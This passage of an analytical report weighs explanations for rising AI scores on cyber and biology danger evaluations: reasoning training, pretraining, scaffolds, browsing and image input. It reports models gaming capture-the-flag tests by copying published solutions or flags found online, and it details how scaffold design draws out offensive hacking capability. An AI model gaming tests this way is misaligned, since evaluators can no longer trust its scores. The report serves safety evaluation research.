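A model's 256-try score can fall even as it gains new skills. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, the model began to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no observed successes, the 256-try score rose above the base model's on difficult tests, presumably because the model learned to avoid approaches that had failed.

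Small improvements can also add up to what looks like a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%.

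Wang and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps, which is also why long attacks are hard. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time. They call this a new ability. A supporter of the pretraining view could reply that the model could also succeed without this training, since about 1,230 tries would give it a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 17 tries for the trained model. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a model that needs 1,230 tries is able to do the task.

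#### Models that act and get feedback

Single answers to mathematics problems are a poor guide to exploitation. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one found, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 tries and the base model solved 77. The two models differed on six questions, five of which only the trained model solved. This is weak evidence that training helped, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect.

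Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that the trained models kept their lead over the base model as the number of tries grew, on four kinds of interactive task. Given the same situation as the base model in a programming task, a trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time, so its individual decisions were no better than the base model's. After the experimenters inserted a mistake, it chose the better step 67.3% of the time and went on to finish the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

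This is the best evidence against a fixed ceiling for tasks like exploitation, because retrying from the start can't replace recovering from an error halfway through a long task. The advantage shrank or disappeared when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, so a cyber test that allows few turns could miss most of what this kind of training adds.

#### What the base model has to supply

Researchers have also looked inside the models for new skills, with conflicting results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end. The two results are compatible if training leaves most of a model's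 internal workings unchanged and adds a few features.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, as long as complete solutions appear often enough to earn rewards. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some models that could reliably perform every step still did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this.

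*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by controlling every training stage. Reinforcement learning increased what a model could solve in 128 tries by up to 42%, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. There were no such gains on tasks that pretraining had already covered or on tasks too far beyond it.

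None of these experiments covers a hazardous task, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. Still, Qu's distinction suggests that better pretraining should help most when a model lacks knowledge, as when a troubleshooting question depends on an obscure property of a reagent. Reasoning training can help when the model has to combine things it already knows, as in a CTF that uses familiar techniques in an unfamiliar order.

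### How much the ceiling matters in practice

AISI averages over ten tries, so its scores measure how often models succeed and are a poor guide to which tasks they can solve at all. If reasoning training raised the success rate on many apprentice-level tasks from 5% to 40%, AISI's curve would rise steeply even if no task became newly solvable. Reasoning training could therefore have caused most of the measured rise even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limits of what models can solve.

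Explaining the rise by pretraining requires evidence that newer base models solve more tasks *per try* than older ones did. Comparing one base model before and after reasoning training can't show this.

Tests with few tries can also make a task look impossible for a model that would occasionally solve it. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time. After ten failures, an evaluator can only rule out success rates above about 26% (with 95% confidence). With many more tries, earlier models might therefore have completed some of the expert-level cyber tasks that no model completed before April 2025.

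A model's ceiling over many attempts matters little to an attacker who can make only a few. Failed attempts against a live network may alert its defenders, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and time. A model that succeeds 40% of the time is far more useful to such an attacker than one that succeeds 5% of the time, regardless of which stage of training produced the improvement.

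The ceiling matters more when failed attempts have few consequences and a program can recognise success, as when someone looks for flaws in their own copy of a piece of software. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand tries may then be good enough, and reasoning training mainly reduces the computing needed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training which eliminates rare successes can make a model less useful for this kind of search, even as its average score improves. Evaluators who want to know what a patient attacker could do therefore need to measure success over many tries as well as the average score.

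### The hidden-base problem

Comparisons between commercial models usually can't hold pretraining fixed, as experiments on open models can, because outsiders don't know which base model a reasoning model uses. If the reasoning model has a newer base than the ordinary model it is compared with, the difference in their scores includes the improvement in pretraining.

OpenAI has not identified o3's base model, which Epoch AI thinks could be GPT-4.1. Suppose o3 performs as well as GPT-4o would with ten times the pretraining compute, but its actual base model already performed as well as GPT-4o would with three times the compute. Reasoning would then account for a gain equivalent to only about 3.3 times the pretraining compute. The name "GPT-4o" also covers several models, and Epoch compared o1 with a version from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

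Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 can also understate how much reasoning training helped. According to Epoch, V3 was partly distilled from an earlier version of R1, so the supposedly ordinary model had already picked up some of the effects of reasoning training. This may partly explain R1's small lead over V3 in software engineering.

### Pretraining behind the models of 2026

AISI's cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are scores for finished models, so they can't show whether the results came from larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning or both. The same is true of any biology score for a finished model. To separate the causes, an evaluator would need to know how much computation went into pretraining and how the base model performs on the same tasks.

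Outside estimates of pretraining compute are incomplete. When Epoch tried to measure the gain from reasoning training in 2025, it had to leave out Google's Gemini models because it had no compute estimates for them.

A reader's comment on a post in The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack publication about AI, gives a sense of the possible scale, though it is a weak source. Writing soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the reader estimated that training the largest models then in use took up to 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times as many as the original GPT-4. The reader expected training systems to support up to 5 × 10^27 operations in 2026, a further fiftyfold increase.

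Epoch estimates that reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Compute grew at most fivefold from GPT-4 to the end of 2024, which suggests that reasoning training contributed more in that period, though better data and methods also made each operation more effective. If the forecast fiftyfold increase happened and most of it went into pretraining, pretraining could then have contributed more than the first round of reasoning training did. But the forecast describes what the hardware could support, and developers can use that capacity for reinforcement learning instead.

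## The case for better scaffolds and test conditions

If evaluators improved their scaffolds, tools and token budgets during 2024 and 2025, cyber scores would have risen even without better models. On this view, the models of early 2024 could already do more than their scores suggested, and part of the later jump came from evaluators learning how to test models.

### Old models in new scaffolds

Some of the best evidence dates from 2024, when reasoning models were new or did not yet exist. In June of that year, Google's Project Zero security team redesigned the agent for two parts of a Meta security benchmark. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one part and from 24% to 76% on the other.

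*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) cites that result and reports a similar one. The paper came from Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, and used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level challenges. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the challenges, and the benchmark's developers had reported 40% for GPT-4. Another team had reached 72% with a scaffold that included interactive tools.

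The original InterCode scaffold gave a model ten actions per task and showed it only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues showed the model the whole history, allowed up to 30 turns, installed common security software in advance and required commands in a fixed format. They also used ReAct prompting, in which the model writes a thought before each action. Their best agent solved 95% of the tasks with five attempts at each.

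| Model | Scaffold | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | Original | 1 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 50% |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | New | 5 | 92% |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | New | 5 | 95% |

GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, went from 50% to 92% with the new scaffold and half as many attempts, so the scaffold added at least 42 points. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in the original scaffold added 27 points on a single attempt. On these easy tasks, the better scaffold therefore raised GPT-4o's score more than switching to a reasoning model did.

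The lead over earlier teams is less impressive than it looks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks that their setup could not support, while the team that scored 72% counted all 100. If that team solved none of those 15, it would have scored 85% on the other 85. Contamination is also likely. One of the agents sometimes submitted the flag from a different task, and Turtayev and colleagues think OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark. That would have helped GPT-4o in both scaffolds, though a scaffold with more turns gives a model more chances to submit a memorized flag.

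Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement. ReAct is part of the scaffold, but it works by getting an ordinary model to reason in writing before it acts. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that models needed reasoning *training* to solve such tasks, but it does little to show that reasoning itself was unimportant.

AISI tested the effect of a scaffold on a harder set of tasks. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, which AISI does not name, by changing the tool for running commands, the standing instructions and the way the agent handled long tasks. With the same model and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate was nearly ten percentage points higher than with AISI's previous best scaffold.

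The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. This almost eightfold gain in token efficiency could easily be mistaken for the effect of more inference compute.

The best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 points between early 2024 and late 2025. AISI measured a ten-point gain from scaffolding, which would be a quarter of that rise, but it used a different mix of tasks. AISI describes the scored tasks as its development set in one place and as separate from the development tasks in another. If its staff tuned the scaffold on the tasks they later scored, the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

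AISI made a second comparison using SWE-bench, the test of software repair. It tracked the strongest model in a basic ReAct scaffold and the strongest agent anyone had built with an elaborate one. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold provided an "almost 40% increase" in the average success rate. AISI doesn't specify whether this increase is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A starting score of 30% would rise to about 70% if it means percentage points, or to about 42% if it means a relative increase.

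According to AISI, a new model in a basic scaffold historically did not match the previous generation's best agent. By that measure, a good scaffold improved performance more than a new generation of models did. The gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether scores are nearing the test's maximum, or whether scaffold developers have yet to catch up with the newest models.

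*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap from an earlier forecasting study, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Anthropic did not present that model as a reasoning model, so this is another large gain that did not depend on reasoning training.

### Two sets of scores for o1-preview

A model's score can change even when the test conditions look the same. OpenAI tested o1-preview on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and published the results in its *o1 system card* of September 2024. Three months later, its *o1 system card* for the full o1 gave higher scores for o1-preview.

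| o1-preview, success within 12 attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| December | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The difference between the lowest and highest rows is partly due to OpenAI's improvements to the model between the near-final and final versions. If the December scores belong to the final version, those improvements account for about 70% of the total rise on high-school tasks and about 36% on professional ones. The rest, including the whole rise on collegiate tasks, came after the model was finished.

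OpenAI calls the later difference slight, although the professional score more than doubled. It attributes the difference to "updated evaluation methodology" but does not explain what it updated. Both cards list 12 attempts per task, up to 60 rounds of tool use, the same Linux system and the same rules for choosing tasks. The change must therefore be in something else, such as the prompts, the scaffold, the particular tasks or repairs to faulty ones. Repairs are plausible, since OpenAI described in September a challenge that had failed to start because of a bug in its test system. The collegiate set was also much smaller than the professional one, so a few tasks could change its score a lot.

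This makes it risky to compare OpenAI's cyber scores across reports. Someone who compared o1-preview's September score with a later model's would credit the later model with an improvement that o1-preview also showed when OpenAI changed its method.

CTF scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to security skill. In December, the full o1 did no better than o1-preview, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

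METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, found further signs that early tests understated what reasoning models could do. OpenAI gave METR an early version of o1-preview about two weeks before the tests ended, and o1-preview itself six days before. In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and did worse than existing public models on a range of long computer tasks. When METR adapted the scaffold, partly by generating several options at each step and having the model choose among them, o1-preview matched the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in the basic scaffold. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

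Similarly, the full o1 did worse than a public model in the basic scaffold but better than the best public model after METR adapted the scaffold. Even then, METR judged about 70% of the failures to be probably spurious, including cases where o1 used its tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

Scaffolds built for ordinary models therefore probably hid some of the early benefit of reasoning training. As evaluators learned to work with reasoning models, the models' scores would have risen again without any new training. Supporters of the scaffold view would attribute that second rise to better testing, though supporters of reasoning training could reply that better testing only uncovered an ability the training had already produced.

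Developers acknowledge the problem in general terms. OpenAI wrote in December that its results were a lower bound, because longer runs, other prompts, more fine-tuning or different scaffolds might draw out more capability. AISI gives a similar warning. A lower bound is useful for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, but the difference between two lower bounds may be larger or smaller than the difference between the models' actual capabilities.

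Readers of academic papers often can't tell which test conditions applied. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In the paper's illustration, if nine separate choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, the test captures only 63% of it (0.95^9). Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real settings interact, so one good choice can partly make up for a bad one.

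### Scaffold and thinking in the same experiment

In a more recent study, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both the scaffold and the amount of thinking. They built PentestGPT v2, a scaffold for authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system. They compared it with four rival scaffolds on 104 web security tasks, using three models whose thinking mode they could turn on and off. The same rival did best of the four with every model.

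| Model | Best rival, thinking off | Best rival, thinking on | PentestGPT v2, thinking off | PentestGPT v2, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 61% | 76% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 54% | 76% | 79% |

The headline figures of 91% and 61% are each the best of three runs, and the averages are 89% and 59%. The headline figures also come from different models. With Claude Opus 4.5 in both scaffolds, the figures are 91% and 60%.

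In tests by Deng and colleagues, a better scaffold raised scores far more than thinking did. PentestGPT v2 beat the best rival scaffold by 24 to 31 points. Thinking added 6 to 10 points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and scaffold, and 3 points in the other.

The gains from the scaffold and from thinking are also roughly additive. Thinking raised GPT-5.2's score by 9 points in either scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 4 points more from thinking in PentestGPT v2 than in the rival scaffold, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 5 points less. Scores varied by two or three points between runs, so these differences could be chance. The results give little support to AISI's suggestion that reasoning and scaffolds strengthen each other. But turning thinking off leaves reasoning training in place, and AISI may mean an interaction between the scaffold and that training.

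Deng and colleagues designed the winning scaffold themselves and ran its four rivals with their default settings and original tools. Tuning the rivals might have narrowed the gap. The rivals were also weak baselines. With GPT-5.2 thinking, they scored between 50% and 61%, while a plain scaffold that let the model run commands and react to the results scored 54%. Better tools raised the plain scaffold's score to 68%, a planning method raised it to 77%, and a separate memory to 85%.

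The pattern was different on a simulated network of five computers, where the model took control of two with the plain scaffold. Better tools alone did not increase that number, but planning raised it to three and memory to four. A scaffold can therefore supply some of the planning that a model lacks on long attacks, though each increase was only one computer.

### How much of the jump scaffolds can explain

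If two models score differently in the same scaffold, a difference in scaffolds can't be the reason. Deng and colleagues also ran five older scaffolds with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Every scaffold did better with GPT-5, by 6 to 15 points on the web tasks. The worst result with GPT-5 (40%) was slightly higher than the best with GPT-4o (39%), so choosing the best of the five scaffolds couldn't make up for using the older model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

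The scaffolds' scores also moved closer together. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 12 points with GPT-4o and 9 points with GPT-5, or 44% and 22.5% of the lowest score. Deng and colleagues think the older designs mainly worked around weaknesses, such as short memory and poor knowledge of security tools, that are less severe in newer models. If so, newer models can do some of what evaluators once had to build into a scaffold.

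Results for other recent models are mixed. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code, Anthropic's specialised coding scaffold, nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, outperformed METR's default scaffolds in tests of how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Four scaffolds also scored about the same on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. But *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that switching to Claude Code greatly improved Claude Opus 4.5's score on a test of reproducing scientific results. Correcting some grading errors also raised the score.

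Using one scaffold for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison either. In the original InterCode scaffold, the 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the newer GPT-4o by 17 points on a single attempt, and METR's basic scaffold made o1 look worse than a public model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent the ranking of the same models was across different scaffolds. Its reliability score ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, where changing only the scaffold could substantially change which models appeared best, to 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench.

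Training can make a model's performance depend more on its scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to work as command-line agents and found that every one lost performance in at least one scaffold it had not trained with. The untuned models' scores varied much less between scaffolds. Since OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, part of o3's advantage may likewise depend on giving it tools in a familiar form.

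In a stronger version of the scaffold view, scaffolds were necessary for the jump but helped only once models could plan. METR's work with o1-preview best supports this version, because the same adaptations helped o1-preview much more than other models. GPT-4o's rise to 92% on InterCode-CTF is evidence against it, at least for short, easy tasks. Even GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 83% when it replaced GPT-4o in the best agent, although o1-preview still wrote the plan.

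A fairer test would put an ordinary model from 2024 into a scaffold from late 2025 and give it tasks that take many steps. Deng and colleagues came close to this, but they ran GPT-4o only in the older scaffolds and evaluated PentestGPT v2 with newer models. If GPT-4o in PentestGPT v2 scored close to 76%, as GPT-5.2 did with thinking off, scaffolding would explain most of the difference on those web tasks. If it stayed near 39%, the scaffold's benefit would depend on improvements in the models.

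Scaffolds are a much weaker explanation for the biology results, because written troubleshooting questions require no tools. Better prompts or more attempts could raise those scores, but the large scaffold gains described here all come from tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again.

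## The case for browsing and image input

Scores on hazardous tasks may have risen because AI models gained web browsing and image input. A model that can't browse can use only what it learned in training, which may not cover recent work, and it may get obscure details wrong. If it accepts only text, it also depends on the user to describe what went wrong, which is hard for a novice who doesn't know what a contaminated dish looks like. By 2025, some leading AI products had both features.

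Browsing and image input could explain gains in biology that scaffolds can't, because a model might find a similar failed experiment online and see the cause of a failure in a photograph.

Browsing clearly helps with some questions. In OpenAI's test of facts about people, GPT-4o answered 50% correctly, o1 answered 55%, and deep research, OpenAI's web-searching system, answered 86%. Deep research differed from o1 in more than web access, but o1 was only five points better than GPT-4o, so search probably accounts for most of the jump from o1 to deep research. Unlike these facts, the answer to a security exercise or a laboratory problem may not be written down anywhere.

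### Capture-the-flag tasks with and without the web

In February 2025, OpenAI ran deep research on its capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), with browsing on and with browsing off, and gave it 16 attempts at each task. For the runs without browsing, OpenAI checked that every task could still be solved offline and downloaded the necessary software in advance. These are the results for the version it released:

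| Level | 12 tries, no browsing | 12 tries, browsing | 1 try, browsing | 1 try, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With 12 tries, browsing added 23 points on professional tasks and 36 on collegiate ones. But the tasks came from public competitions, and people often publish their solutions afterwards. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had read crucial steps, or the flag itself, in an account of the same task. After it removed those runs, the single-try scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination. (It used single-try scores here because some tasks no longer had 12 valid runs.)

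The drop gives a rough idea of how common contamination was. Suppose every removed run had succeeded, and let c be the share of professional runs removed. The success rate among the rest is then

(0.296 − c) / (1 − c)

which equals 17.7% when c is about 14%, or one run in seven. If some of the removed runs failed, the share must have been larger. The same calculation gives at least 29% for collegiate tasks and 9% for high-school tasks. It treats all the runs at a level as one pool, so it is only approximate if OpenAI averaged the scores task by task.

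Contamination inflates scores more when a model gets several tries at each task. A model with a one-in-seven chance of finding a task's solution online on each try has an 84% chance of finding it at least once in 12 tries. This may be why browsing raised the 12-try score on professional tasks by 23 points, while removing contaminated runs lowered the single-try score by only 12 points.

Even without browsing, deep research did much better than o1 on collegiate and professional tasks. Web access therefore can't explain the whole improvement between those two models.

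#### How to tell a search from a leak

If the model opens a published solution and copies the flag, the run clearly doesn't measure its ability to break into the system. Runs are harder to classify when the model comes across part of a solution, or the task's source code, without looking for it. They are also harder to classify when it searches for a solution and finds only accounts of other tasks, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

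OpenAI gave these examples but did not set out a full rule for sorting the runs. At the time, it was still building classifiers to measure the problem and working on ways to block sites that contained answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes a more complete procedure for two laboratory tests. OpenAI removed sites on a blocklist from the search results. A classifier then flagged runs that looked like cheating, and people reviewed every flagged run. Reviewers can catch false alarms this way, but they don't see leaks that the classifier misses.

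Removing contaminated runs can also bias the remaining score. If the model mostly searches for solutions when it is stuck, the discarded runs are mostly ones where it was struggling, so the remaining score is too high. If it searches at the start of every task, OpenAI may have discarded runs that would have succeeded anyway, and the score may be too low. The fairest comparison uses new tasks with no published solutions, and OpenAI said in February that it was building such tests.

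Turning browsing off doesn't remove every leak either, because solutions to old competition tasks may have been in the model's pretraining data. The 47% score without browsing may therefore overstate how well the model would do on new tasks.

Real intruders use search engines too, and may find a published account of how to exploit a known flaw. A model that finds and follows such an account is useful to them, so for attacks on known flaws, 70% may be closer to the truth than 47%. But finding an exact solution to an old exercise is easier than adapting a description of a flaw to a different system, and searching for published accounts doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has described.

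### Laboratory questions with and without the web

The same evaluation included several biology tests. Browsing had a small effect on most of them, including three that were already public and could have leaked in the same way as the CTFs.

| Test | Questions | Already public? | Effect of browsing on deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | Yes | 28% with, 27% without |
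| BioLP-Bench | 800 | Yes | 2-point difference |
| Biology part of WMDP | 1,520 | Yes | 3 points higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | No | 4-point difference |
| SecureBio's virology questions | 350 | No | Higher |

ProtocolQA is the benchmark most like AISI's troubleshooting tests. Each question adds a serious error to a published protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix it. The 19 PhD scientists OpenAI tested had a median score of 42%, so the model, at 28%, had plenty of room to improve. Its score barely changed even though it could search for the original protocols.

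With 108 questions, one percentage point is about one question, so the test could easily miss a true gain of a few points. It would be much less likely to miss a gain as large as the one on CTFs.

On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model scored 90% with browsing. It could already answer most of the questions without searching, so browsing could add little. The result for tacit knowledge is unclear because OpenAI reports scores of 68% and 72% "with and without browsing" but also reports a four-point gain from browsing. Either OpenAI listed the scores in the wrong order or browsing lowered the score.

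OpenAI credits browsing with a real improvement on the 350 virology questions supplied by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The questions were unpublished, so the model could find useful background but not the answers. The released version of deep research scored 55% with browsing. An internal version without the final safety training scored 62%, the highest of any model and 21 points above GPT-4o.

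Several differences could account for the 21-point gap. Unlike GPT-4o, deep research could browse and had reasoning training. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach it to search, read files and combine information from many websites, and turning browsing off doesn't undo that training. The gap shrinks by 7 points if the released version of deep research is used instead. If browsing added between one and four points, as it did on most of the other biology tests, the other differences explain most of the gap. But searching may help more on the virology questions than on those tests, so this is only a guess.

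AISI's study of novices writing virology protocols also suggests that access to information is only part of the explanation. The comparison group could search the internet too, so the model users' advantage must have come from what the model did with the information or from knowledge it already had.

#### Finding the parts and putting them together

AISI's plasmid design test is better evidence for the browsing view. A plasmid is a circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. To design one, a model has to find several DNA sequences and combine them correctly in a text file. AISI gave models web search and specialist biology software, then scored how well they retrieved the sequences.

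AISI gave the model the database references in the easy version, but in the hard version the model had to work out which sequences it needed and how to get them. By late 2025, models could retrieve sequences in the hard version too. AISI says that AI help might cut the design work from weeks to days, mainly because of agentic abilities such as retrieving information from several sources, combining it and using specialist software.

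Models still struggled to produce a complete design. For example, they might find the right sequences but join them in the wrong order. They had improved faster at retrieving information than at planning how to use it.

This result shows that tools are necessary, since a model without web access can't download a sequence it doesn't remember, but not that tools caused the improvement over time. If AISI gave early and late models the same tools, the rise must have come from the models learning to use them better. The reinforcement learning that taught deep research to browse could produce such a gain, which would then be due to both browsing and reasoning training.

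#### Later tests

The August 2025 model card also compares scores with and without tools on general tests. OpenAI had trained its gpt-oss models to browse the web and run Python code. With the larger model at its highest reasoning level, tools raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 80.1% to 80.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard collection of questions from many subjects, they raised it from 14.9% to 19.0%. Neither test is about hazardous work, and OpenAI does not separate the effect of browsing from that of Python, but the pattern resembles the biology results, with tools helping a little on one test and somewhat more on the other.

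OpenAI also built a troubleshooting test whose answers should not be available through a search engine. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each protocol. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models tested but scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile for human experts. Models that beat the average expert on other tests could still score below a strong expert when the details came from experience.

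OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how little a browser can help when no one has written down the answer. In one test, the model had to identify the one of five similar protein designs that would bind to a target. OpenAI gave it a computer, a browser and predicted structures, but did not tell it how many of the five worked. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.4% of the tasks in four tries. Someone who knew that exactly one design worked would guess right 20% of the time on a single try.

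Repeating the 2025 CTF comparison would reveal little about newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 saturated the professional tasks, so browsing could raise the 12-try score by almost nothing. ProtocolQA is not yet saturated. In April 2026, every model OpenAI compared still scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%.

### What image input can explain

Many laboratory problems are visible, but a novice may not know which feature of a dish or an instrument reading matters, so a written description can leave out the detail that explains the failure. A model given a photograph doesn't depend on the user to notice that detail.

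The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of practical knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) classifies it as a test of formal and tacit knowledge. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of its 279 questions need images. On this test, o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists tested.

Scoring 43.8%, as o3 did, would be hard without using the images. Reflection AI counts 107 of the 279 questions as text-only, so a model that answered all of those correctly and every image question wrongly would score 38%. Meta counts 101 text-only questions, so the proportion may vary between versions of the test. o3 almost certainly got some of the image questions right.

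But GPT-4o could already read images in May 2024, almost a year before OpenAI released o3, so image input alone can't explain why o3 does better. If images explain the gain, it must be because newer models understand them better, which could come from better pretraining, reasoning training or both.

If newer models improve as much on the test's text-only questions as on its image questions, better vision can't be the main cause, but it probably is if they improve only on the image questions. The images don't seem to be the only hard part of the test, since experts scored just 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI.

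Results on SecureBio's 350 questions support the same conclusion. GPT-4o scored about 41% on the same image-based test as deep research, so adding image input does not explain the 21-point gap between them. In August 2025, OpenAI reported results on this set for its gpt-oss models, which can't accept images, and said that every model scored above the average human baseline of 40%. It did not explain how it handled the images. The text-only models either answered a version without images or did fairly well without seeing them, and in both cases a model could pass the human baseline without vision.

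That baseline needs care, because OpenAI later compared models' scores on 350 SecureBio questions with a much lower one, a median of 22.1% for experts in the field. GPT-4o's 41% is barely above the first baseline and nearly double the second. The format may be one reason for the difference. In February 2025, OpenAI let the model choose a single answer from a list, which makes lucky guesses more likely than a stricter format would. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, even if the test's name and number of questions are the same.

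#### AISI's tests with photographs

AISI's own image tests are closer to what a novice might ask for help with. They pair a photograph with a question about a problem in following a protocol, such as identifying colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. AISI used three sets of questions and ran each task 20 times for every model. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets.

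For a long time, the models' advice was far worse than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, about a year after they had done so on text troubleshooting. Image input was necessary for this result, because a model can't interpret a photograph without it. But image input was not enough by itself, since some models had it even before GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

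The delay is consistent with models first having to learn to reason about what they saw. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop and rotate an image while reasoning, which let it re-examine details before deciding what had gone wrong. But AISI does not name the models that outperformed the experts, and better image data in pretraining could have produced the same delay. Testing one model on the same photographs with its thinking mode on and off would help distinguish these explanations.

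## Whether the timing fits reasoning models

If reasoning training caused most of the jumps, progress should have sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. An earlier speed-up would need another cause. Testers have published few cyber or biology scores for named models from before that date, so most of the evidence about timing comes from general tests.

### Epoch AI's search for a change of pace

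Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several ways of describing progress on four measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Epoch uses the logarithm of this length, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

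Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is one straight line, which means steady progress. The "reasoning split" has a separate line for each kind of model, with t as the time in years:

ordinary models: score = a₁ + b₁t

reasoning models: score = a₂ + b₂t

The two lines don't have to meet, so reasoning models can start with a sudden gain and also improve faster afterwards. The other six curves let progress speed up regardless of the kind of model. They range from a line with at most one bend to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

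A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still be wrong, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For the capabilities index, it fitted them to data up to June 2024 and measured their errors over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out.

The reasoning split predicted best across the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But the split had an advantage because it uses a model's type as well as its date. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so a gradual speed-up remains possible.

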